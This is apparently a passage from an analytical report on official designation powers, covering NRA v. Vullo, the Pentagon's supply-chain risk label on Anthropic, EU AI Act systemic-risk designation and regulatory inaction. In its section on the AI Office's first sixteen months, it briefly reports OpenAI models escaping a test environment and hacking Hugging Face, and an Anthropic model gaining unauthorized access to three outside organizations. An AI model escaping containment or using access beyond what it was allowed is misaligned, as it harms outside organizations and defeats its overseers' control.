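In 2018 New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged banks and insurers to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered insurers leniency on unrelated violations if they cut their ties with it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that, if the allegation was true, Vullo had violated the NRA's right to free speech. The ruling leaves officials free to criticize a group but bars them from coercing companies into punishing it for its views.

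Supervisors had a legitimate reason to care about reputation, because a bank depends on its depositors' confidence. Some disfavored customers also posed real dangers. Silvergate, a California bank that served crypto firms, announced in March 2023 that it would close after those firms withdrew most of their deposits. But an examiner could have described that danger as a liquidity risk without judging whether the customers were respectable. Banks also close accounts for reasons of their own, such as the cost of money-laundering checks, so a closed account does not prove that a supervisor asked for the closure.

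The OCC and the FDIC stopped examining banks for reputation risk in March 2025, and the Federal Reserve followed in June. In August President Trump ordered regulators to remove the concept from their guidance, complaining in particular about the treatment of conservatives. In October the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule that would forbid examiners to criticize a bank over reputation risk, or to press it to drop customers because of their views or lawful business. The agencies were still working on binding rules in 2026. The change removes the easiest pretext for pressing a bank to drop a customer, though an examiner who dislikes the customer can still cite money-laundering risk. It also means a supervisor can no longer raise a scandal until it shows up as another kind of risk.

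### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk. US defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance laws were not written with AI in mind. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

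On February 24 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a risk or declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

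The government gave its reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2, the next working day. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote it, argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party. He also objected that the company wanted to restrict lawful operations, had questioned one use of Claude, and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

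Hegseth had invoked two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. One law covers the military's sensitive information systems and refers to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". It was passed after Congress raised concerns about supply chains in 2010. Judge Rita Lin ruled on Anthropic's challenge under that law in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026). She held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond.

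Much of the ruling concerns how the stated danger differed from the facts. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before use. Government lawyers stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during operations and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. They also conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with the company.

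Lin also identified signs that the official reasons were a pretext. The Pentagon had recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was conducting the negotiations, provided it instead. The law also required the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures, and Lin found no evidence that it had done so.

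The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had silently refused its terms, and that the continuing talks showed the dispute was not about speech. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that judges may review national security claims. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

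The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which makes it easier to apply to a US company with no hostile ties. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law, two to one. The majority saw "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026) and considered it the secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority also accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as a security risk.

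Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate a product, and that its history concerned hostile states (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). She considered a contractor that openly enforced its own terms a different matter.

The different wording of the two laws explains only part of the disagreement between the courts. On retaliation and fair procedure, the courts considered largely the same events and reached opposite results. The majority's point about influence has some merit, because a buyer can't fully inspect a model and must trust whoever trains the next version. That would be a good reason to stop buying Claude, but it does less to explain why the Pentagon needed to label the company a national security risk.

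Anthropic's lawyer made this argument at the hearing in May, as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had to act quickly. A better answer is that if the Pentagon only ended its own purchases, Claude would remain in other contractors' products. Lin considered that argument too, but noted that Michael had not mentioned it in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors. On the published record, the evidence of an improper purpose is stronger than the evidence of a danger specific to Anthropic.

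On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider the ruling, either through the same panel or with all its judges. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

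### How far the Pentagon case applies to safety duties

The Pentagon was acting partly as a customer, and a customer can stop buying a product without proving that it is dangerous. A safety regulator, by contrast, must justify the duties it imposes, but a company that accepts them can normally keep selling. Courts also tend to defer more to the military than to a financial or product regulator, particularly in wartime. The appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" on the company's side.

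The aims also differ, because the Pentagon penalized a company for insisting on limits to the use of its model, whereas a safety duty would normally require limits. Constantin points out that the same dispute could not arise under the EU's AI Act, because the Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. MetLife's designation is therefore a closer parallel to a power to impose safety duties.

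The Pentagon case is still relevant for two reasons. First, an official was predicting a named company's future conduct under a loosely worded law, and so could present a grievance as a risk. Second, the label did damage beyond its legal effect, as more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about being associated with the company. A regulator that calls a company's model dangerous could cause similar alarm, even if the only legal consequence were more testing.

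### Who decides, on what grounds and how soon a court can respond

| Case | Who decided | What the law required first | Time from lawsuit to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetLife | A council, by a two-thirds vote that had to include the Treasury secretary | Notice, a chance to be heard and a written explanation | 14 months |
| NRA | One state regulator, through guidance and alleged private pressure | No formal finding | Six years, to a ruling that the suit could proceed |
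| Anthropic in California | The secretary | A written finding that milder measures would not work, and notice to Congress | 17 days to a temporary block, over five months to the main ruling |
| Anthropic in Washington | The secretary | A similar finding, with notice to the company unless the matter was urgent | 30 days to the refusal of a temporary block, over six months to the main ruling |

Requiring several people to agree makes it harder for one official to pursue a grievance, but it also takes time. The council designated MetLife 17 months after beginning its detailed review of the company, while Hegseth took one week to go from the ultimatum to a signed designation. A faster safeguard would be to have the risk assessed by an official who is not in dispute with the company. The Pentagon's own regulations required this separation, but the Pentagon did not follow them.

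A duty to give reasons helps only if someone checks them. Hegseth stated in writing that milder measures were unavailable, but Lin dismissed the statement as boilerplate because nothing in the record supported it. The duty also has no effect on pressure that never becomes a formal decision. If a bank drops a customer after talking to its examiner, the customer has no order to appeal. If lawmakers make a formal power very hard to use, officials may turn to informal pressure instead.

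Courts can require a fair procedure while leaving a protective measure in force. Lin cited an August 2026 decision in which the appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a technology company, notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a Chinese military company. The court sent the case back to the Pentagon but left the label in place. That remedy is suitable when the danger is real and the authority handled it carelessly, but it is inadequate when the danger is a pretext, because the official can write a better justification while the punishment continues.

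For a company that depends on government contracts, the decision on temporary relief may matter more than the final ruling. Anthropic got one designation blocked within weeks, but the other stayed in force. Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. A later victory could remove the designation but might not bring back the business. Extra duties to test a model or report on it are usually easier to undo than excluding a company, so an authority can reasonably impose them on weaker evidence.

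## The EU power to designate AI models and its first months of use

Designating an AI model under the EU's AI Act has much lighter consequences than the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, because the provider can keep selling the model. Every provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It must protect the model against cyberattack as well.

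The power to designate has been law since August 2025. Nothing public shows that the Commission has ever used it.

### Two ways into the category

Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in the category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations by a computer). The total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

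The compute threshold, like a bank's capital ratio, takes effect without an official's decision. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once the model passes the threshold or is clearly going to. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission must reject the argument unless the provider proves it.

A provider must also notify the Commission of a model below the threshold if the model in fact matches the most capable ones. No presumption applies there, so the provider is the first to assess whether its model qualifies. The Act does not specify which benchmarks count. Article 51 requires the Commission to add benchmarks and adjust the threshold "when necessary", which in practice leaves the timing to the Commission.

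The standard also changes as the most advanced models improve. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact. A cheap model as capable as the best models of 2024 might be dangerous but still fall far short of the best models of 2026. The Commission could then designate it only by arguing that its impact was equivalent, for instance because many businesses used it.

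### Duties and choices

EU laws use "shall" for a duty and "may" for a choice, and the table sorts the relevant provisions this way. Its last row covers *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, adopted in March 2025. The regulation set up the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| Provision | "Shall" | "May" |
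|---|---|---|
| Article 51 | A model with high-impact capabilities shall count as having systemic risk. The Commission shall update the thresholds when necessary. | |
| Article 52(1) | The provider shall notify the Commission within two weeks. | The Commission may designate a model that nobody notified. |
| Article 52(2) and (3) | The Commission shall reject weak arguments for an exception. | The provider may argue for an exception. |
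| Article 52(4) | | The Commission may designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, on its own initiative or after an alert. |
| Article 52(5) | The Commission shall take a request for reassessment into account. | The provider may ask for reassessment after six months. The Commission may carry one out. |
| Article 52(6) | The Commission shall ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published, and keep it up to date. | |
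| Annex XIII | The Commission shall take seven criteria into account. | |
| Article 90 | An alert shall give reasons. The AI Office shall inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, of any measures. | The panel may send an alert. The Commission may use its investigative powers in response. |
| 2025 regulation, Articles 18 and 19 | The AI Office shall evaluate an alert within two weeks, and shall close it if it takes no measures. | The AI Office may first ask for more information. |

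Almost every step from a first suspicion to a designation is in the right-hand column. The exception is the AI Office's duty to respond to an alert, which it can meet by closing the alert.

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these rules, so no other authority can step in if it waits. The article also requires the Commission to entrust the work to the AI Office, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes as having "sole authority" over general-purpose models. National authorities may only ask the Commission to act.

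The six-month rule protects the Commission from constant requests to reconsider, but it makes a mistaken designation harder to correct. The provider's request must contain reasons that have arisen since the decision, so a provider that thinks the decision was wrong from the start has to go to court, normally within two months.

### What the Commission has to weigh

Annex XIII lists seven criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints in *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*:

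- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training, or stand-ins such as its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
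- the number of registered end users

The annex does not weight its criteria or set a minimum score. The European Commission tells companies that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", so one criterion may be enough to designate a model.

Reach is the only criterion with a numerical threshold. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A small model offered through a popular cloud service could pass that threshold without unusual abilities. Recital 111 suggests that reach alone can create systemic risk, but passing the threshold settles only that criterion, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model.

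The same criteria would therefore let the Commission designate many models or none. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category that stands in for doubts about what these models might do. Flexible criteria help an authority that has decided to act, but are less helpful to an official who expects a lawsuit and wants to show that a designation followed from a rule. MetLife won partly because the US council had departed from its own guidance on how to assess a company. The Commission could reduce its legal risk by publishing a method and keeping to it, and Article 52 lets it specify the criteria further through secondary legislation.

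### How an alert works

Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. Suspicion is a low standard, well below what a US bank examiner needs to issue a finding under the new rules. The procedure is more of an obstacle than the standard.

An alert needs votes from a simple majority of all the panel's members, so a panel of 60 needs 31 votes, however many members take part. Any member may start work on an alert, but under the 2025 regulation, members are paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so an expert who investigates a model on their own initiative is not paid.

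The panel cannot demand documents from a company, but a member appointed as rapporteur by the panel's secretariat may ask the AI Office to obtain them if a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre run the secretariat.

Once an alert arrives, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use Articles 91 to 93, under which the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and require the provider to reduce risks. If the AI Office asks the panel for more information, the alert counts as incomplete and the two weeks start again when the information arrives. The regulation does not limit how often the AI Office can ask.

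The AI Office does not have to explain why it closes an alert, which is a formal warning about a dangerous model. This is odd, because the same regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses to obtain documents for the panel or refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help.

Designation is also missing from the measures that the AI Office must consider. The regulation mentions only Articles 91 to 93, while the power to designate is in Article 52. An alert that a small model belongs in the category would oblige the AI Office to decide whether to investigate, but not whether to designate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) correctly notes that an alert can still lead to a designation. The Commission can designate a model at any time, but it would have to raise the question itself.

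### A model just under the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Synthetic data and fine-tuning add another 1.5 × 10^24. The total of 7.8 × 10^24 is 22% below the threshold.

The company releases the model in January. It compares the model with the leading ones on tests it chose, concludes that it falls short of them, and sends no notification. Nobody has checked that conclusion, and if it is wrong, the company has broken the law.

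In March, university researchers give the model some software tools, find that it can break into computer networks about as well as the best models, and publish the result. The Commission could designate the model that month on its own initiative, without an alert or a vote. It could also ask the company for its test results, but it is not required to do either.

A panel member reads the study and starts to draft an alert, which is also discretionary. The member would like to see the company's internal tests, but getting them would require an appointment as rapporteur, the support of 20 colleagues and the AI Office's agreement, so the member relies on the published study. The panel votes on June 1. The alert needs at least 31 votes in favor, so 30 would not be enough even if nobody opposed it.

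The AI Office must now decide on the alert by June 15, which is its only firm duty. On June 12 it asks for details of how the researchers ran their tests. The panel supplies them on July 10, which moves the deadline to July 24. On that day the AI Office can close the alert without giving reasons. Suppose it opens an evaluation instead, and by October its own tests confirm what the researchers found in March.

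The Commission still does not have to designate the model, even if it agrees that every criterion in Annex XIII supports designation, and it has no deadline for deciding. If it designates the model on December 1, the extra duties begin eleven months after the release, and the company may first ask for reassessment on June 1 of the following year.

The process could have stopped at any of five decisions without anyone breaking a rule: whether to publish or report the finding, draft the alert, vote for it, open an investigation, and designate the model. The researchers would also have had little chance of forcing a decision in court, because the Commission had no duty to designate.

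In fairness to the law, none of these steps is required before the Commission can designate a model. The Commission could have skipped the panel and designated the model in March, whereas the Silicon Valley Bank memorandum could not go out until four offices had approved it. The procedure allows quick designation, but it also lets an authority that is unsure of itself take as long as it likes.

### The first sixteen months

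The duties for providers took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's overview of the rules. In *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor the models in the meantime. Applications for the panel closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint its members until June 1, 2026, so the panel was missing for the first ten months of that year-long gap.

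In February 2026 the Commission set its priorities for the year's secondary legislation. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) describes an internal document that lists procedural rules for general-purpose models among the higher priorities and the criteria for designating a model among the lower ones. The Commission could still designate models, since Annex XIII already applies, but it postponed the work that would make a designation easier to defend.

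A lack of groundwork is a weaker explanation for the postponement. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre had coordinated a pool of experts working on how to tell when a model might pose systemic risks. The European Commission (2025) published six reports from the project, including one on training compute and another that proposed a framework for categorizing models.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. In 2022, US supervisors had the equivalent of about 14 full-time staff on Silicon Valley Bank alone, and the bank still failed. More staff would not guarantee effective supervision, but 36 is a small number for all the leading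 AI developers.

The Commission's investigative powers began on August 2, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the earlier approach had been very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

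Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). His complaint may be unfair to OpenAI. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), by Herbosch, a member of the panel, and Hannes Bastians, notes that the company also disclosed the incident to the AI Office.

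By September the Commission was speaking more firmly. On September 11 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On October 9 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the existing rules adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen that day. The European Commission lists the meeting's subjects as models escaping control, whether people can still monitor how models behave, and AI systems that improve themselves.

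The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had first relied on documents the companies volunteered, but judged these insufficient. The panel contributed questions, and the companies had to say how often their models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

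The panel met again on November 23, for the first time in person. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* suggests that members were still defining their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. In the Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop, the AI Office was also asking outside experts how to evaluate models with systemic risk.

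In early December, Bloomberg reported that the AI Office might open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision could slip to January. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

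### No announced designation or alert, and no list

The European Commission has announced no discretionary designation or qualified alert. Neither its account of the panel's November meeting nor its *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) mentions one, although the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, spoke to the Board on November 18 and the members discussed recent incidents.

A designation or an alert could exist without having been made public. An official list would show whether the Commission had designated a model, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. An alert would be even harder to detect. The 2025 regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but does not mention alerts by name. Panel members have also signed declarations of confidentiality. The panel could have sent an alert that the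 AI Office closed without telling the public.

Article 52 sets no date for publishing the list and allows the Commission to protect trade secrets. Trade secrecy might justify leaving out an unreleased model, but hardly the whole list, since companies advertise most of their models. The AI Office must have some working list, because in August it knew which providers to send the additional questions to.

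The missing list is the clearest shortfall so far. Publishing it is a duty, as is completing the early-intervention rule that the Federal Reserve has left unfinished. The missing list is much less serious than the unfinished rule, because every provider's duties apply even without a list.

### Disuse or fact-gathering

One reading is that the power to designate is already falling out of use. The Commission postponed work on the criteria, took more than eight months after applications closed to appoint the panel it was relying on, and has not published the list. It has also talked about recalling models, its most drastic option, but has not announced any use of a much milder one. Bank supervisors who turned out to have waited too long were similarly active in other ways without taking the formal decision.

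The other reading is that the AI Office has concentrated on the companies whose models caused harm, and that designating those models would have added nothing. The leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly exceed 10^25 operations, so the extra duties already apply to them. The AI Office lacked information about the incidents and asked for it.

The second reading fits those two companies better. The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after gaining the power to do so, rejected voluntary disclosures as too thin, and may open proceedings within about five months of gaining its powers. The Silicon Valley Bank memorandum, by contrast, was still a draft after more than seven months. An authority with a strong bias toward inaction would probably have accepted the companies' own documents.

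Designation would not solve the main legal problem in those cases either, because it determines a model's category, not whether the Act applies to a model that the company has not yet put on the market. The models escaped during internal tests, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) both report that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such tests.

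The same evidence provides very little information about models below the threshold, which the power exists to cover. To show forbearance, a critic would need to name a model that met the criteria and show that the AI Office knew about it and did nothing. Nobody has publicly done this. There may be no qualifying model yet, in which case a well-run authority would also have gone sixteen months without a known designation. But the AI Office's known priorities give little sign that it has been looking for one. No rule requires such a search, and a team of 36 with two major cases to prepare has good reasons to put it off.

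Publishing the list would help to show which of the two readings is right, with few drawbacks. If the list included a model trained with less than 10^25 operations, outsiders would know that its provider had notified it or the Commission had designated it. If it included none, researchers could still compare the list with their own test results and point out any model that seemed to be missing. For now, outsiders cannot tell whether a capable small model is outside the category because the AI Office examined it and found it harmless or because the office has not examined it.

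## Whether disuse is more likely than abuse

The AI Office's silence about smaller models deserves more suspicion if authorities usually leave powers of this kind unused when they are needed. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Critics blame officials more for an intervention they can see than for harm they cannot.
2. The firms an authority might act against are organized, and the people it would protect are not.
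3. Courts review action more readily than inaction.
4. These conditions also hold for the designation of AI models.

Even if all four premises are true, they do not quite establish that disuse is more likely than abuse. They describe officials who want to avoid trouble, but an official who wants to punish a company gains something by acting, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. Dangerous firms may also be rare, which would leave few occasions for disuse. Suppose only two firms in 1,000 are dangerous, and an authority misses both and wrongly designates three safe ones. It has overreached more often than it has failed to act, even though it left 997 firms alone. The premises therefore support a tendency toward inaction, but whether disuse is more likely than abuse also depends on how often action is needed.

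### Blame for harm that nobody sees

Measures to protect the financial system have visible costs now and uncertain benefits later, and Schammo expects this mismatch to strengthen the pressure from vested interests. Keller (2019), in *Debiasing Macroprudential Policy*, adds that an authority usually has to tighten the rules during a boom, when the danger is hardest to see. The measures may also hurt people whom politicians want to help. For example, a limit on mortgages relative to the value of the home mainly excludes young and poorer buyers. If the limit prevents a crisis, nobody can prove that one would have happened without it.

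However, unseen harm can suddenly become visible. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, critics blamed its supervisors for doing too little. An official who expects a disaster within a year or two, and expects it to be traced to their decision, has a strong reason to act. The case for expecting disuse is stronger when harm is slow or hard to trace to one decision. A cyberattack carried out with an AI model could fall into either category, depending on whether investigators can identify the model.

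### Who organizes

In March 2026 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the committee of US regulators that had designated MetLife, proposed to make such designations harder. Asset managers and insurers praised the proposal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026). The council had earlier considered designating some asset managers, but the industry and the Securities and Exchange Commission reportedly stopped the idea at an early stage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025).

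Some organized groups also represent the public. In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, three groups, including the Sierra Club, opposed the proposal because it would make risky firms harder to designate. Firms can also support regulation, since a company that already bears extra duties would benefit if the authority imposed them on a cheaper rival.

Not every authority reports pressure from industry. Keller cites Donald Kohn, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, who told Parliament in 2018 that there was no pressure for light regulation, although Brexit might have been expected to create some. This is modest evidence because Kohn was describing his own committee, but it suggests that the strength of industry lobbying varies between countries.

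### How much the courts matter

US law provides a partial test of the premise about courts, because the same council can designate two kinds of firm and only one kind can sue over it. Nonbank financial companies, such as insurers, can challenge a designation in court within 30 days. Financial market utilities, which process payments and settle trades, can only ask the council for a hearing. All eight utilities that the council designated in 2012 are still designated, but none of the four nonbank companies it has designated still is.

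The premise predicts this pattern, but the two groups differ in other ways. The utilities kept their existing regulators, faced requirements much like the old ones, and gained access to accounts and emergency loans at the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service thinks these designations caused little controversy because the new requirements were similar to existing regulation.

A court removed only one of the four nonbank designations, MetLife's, and the council lifted the other three itself. The MetLife ruling may still have discouraged new designations.

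### Whether AI models fit the argument

The premises about lobbying and courts apply fairly well to AI models. Providers are usually well-funded companies with good lawyers, and they can challenge a designation, while a researcher who wants a model designated has almost no way to force the decision.

The premise about blame is less well supported. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the best-known complaint from the European Parliament was that the AI Office had been too passive. Designation is also fairly mild, so a designated provider has less to complain about than a company that loses its customers.

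But that complaint concerned leading models, which already have the extra duties. The argument is strongest for models below the compute threshold, because few people watch them. An official who designates one can expect a dispute with the provider and little credit from anyone else.

### Four companies in sixteen years

The US council, created in 2010, provides the closest available base rate because it also uses judgment to decide whether to impose extra duties on a named company.

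| Company | Designated | Designation ended | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | The council |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal court |

There is no public record of the council starting the process for any other company since 2014. Even the four designations never had their full effect, because the Federal Reserve proposed stricter standards for these companies but did not finish them before the last company left the list.

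Legal hurdles explain only part of this record. Guidance issued in 2019 allowed designation only if regulating particular activities would not deal with the risk. The council removed that condition in 2023 but still had not designated any firm when the administration changed in January 2025.

The council has a committee that helps it consider, make and review designations. The committee's charter required it to meet every quarter, but it did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, according to CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). The council explained that it had not identified any company to designate. CIGFO, which is made up of the inspectors general of the US financial regulators, accepted this because two other committees meet regularly and look for threats. It suggested changing the charter to require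 meetings only when a company is under in-depth review. That would end the breach of the charter but also remove a regular occasion for asking whether any company should be under review.

The council has also left most of its other powers unused. It has formally recommended that an agency regulate an activity only once, for money market funds in 2012. It has never used its process for settling disputes between agencies over who regulates a firm, or approved the emergency limit on borrowing by large financial companies. Emergency powers should rarely be used, so the unused borrowing limit is weak evidence of inaction. The lack of formal recommendations is stronger evidence, because each of the council's annual reports describes possible threats over hundreds of pages.

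Designation may soon become even rarer. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) says the March 2026 proposal, which the members approved unanimously, would largely restore the 2019 approach. The council was still working on the final text in July, according to the US Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026).

As for abuse, a court found fault with one of the four designations, MetLife's. That is a high rate of error per use, but four cases are far too few to generalize from, and the judge did not find that MetLife was safe. Rates of abuse and disuse also have different denominators, because an authority can overreach only when it acts but can neglect its duty in any year and toward any firm.

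### A capital buffer that few countries raised

The countercyclical capital buffer allows a comparison across many countries. International regulators agreed on it in 2010, after the financial crisis. In a credit boom, the authority requires banks to hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier assets count for more). In a downturn it lowers the requirement so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

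Suppose a bank has $200 billion in risk-weighted assets. A 1% buffer requires it to hold an extra $2 billion of capital. If the bank falls short, it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. If the authority cuts the rate to zero in a recession, the bank can lose $2 billion without facing those limits.

Authorities seldom raised the buffer in its early years. *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Edge and Liang, 2020) found that 14 of 58 countries had used it between 2015 and May 2019. Most were small countries in Scandinavia and eastern Europe, according to *Macroprudential Policy, Leverage, and Bailouts* (Malz, 2019). The United States introduced its version in 2016 and has kept it at zero.

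Where authorities did act, they acted cautiously. No authority has set a buffer rate above 2.5%, according to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2026). The Bank of England has estimated that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting credit.

Many countries have since begun keeping the buffer above zero in normal times. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists 17 jurisdictions that had adopted this policy or were adopting it, with normal rates between 0.5% and 2%. By January 2025, 17 countries in the European Economic Area alone had done so, according to the ESRB (2025). The Philippines followed in 2026, according to Daily Guardian's *BSP approves bank capital buffer reform*. Authorities can still raise the buffer above the normal rate.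 Lithuania, where the normal rate was 1%, announced in July 2026 that it would raise the buffer to 1.25%, according to the ECB's *Macroprudential measures* (2026).

The main reason for the change is that some shocks come without a boom first. The Bank of England released its buffer after the Brexit referendum and again when Covid-19 arrived, and it could not have built one up in time for either. The Basel Committee also reports a reason closer to inaction, which is that authorities find systemic risk hard to identify and may build the buffer too late or make it too small if they wait for clear signs. Hong Kong changed its law in 2023 so that excessive credit growth is no longer a condition for a rate above zero.

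### What low use can mean

None of these counts shows how often an authority should have acted. There may have been little reason to act. Credit was low relative to its long-term trend in many countries after 2008, and the official guidance for the buffer emphasizes that measure.

Malz doubts that the measure is reliable. Total US debt rose from 163% of national income in 1980 to 382% in 2009, which raised the trend so much that a ratio of about 350% a decade later counted as low. Malz does not advocate the buffer and thinks regulators overestimate their ability to spot a crisis coming, but he found it "somewhat odd" that so few countries had raised the buffer.

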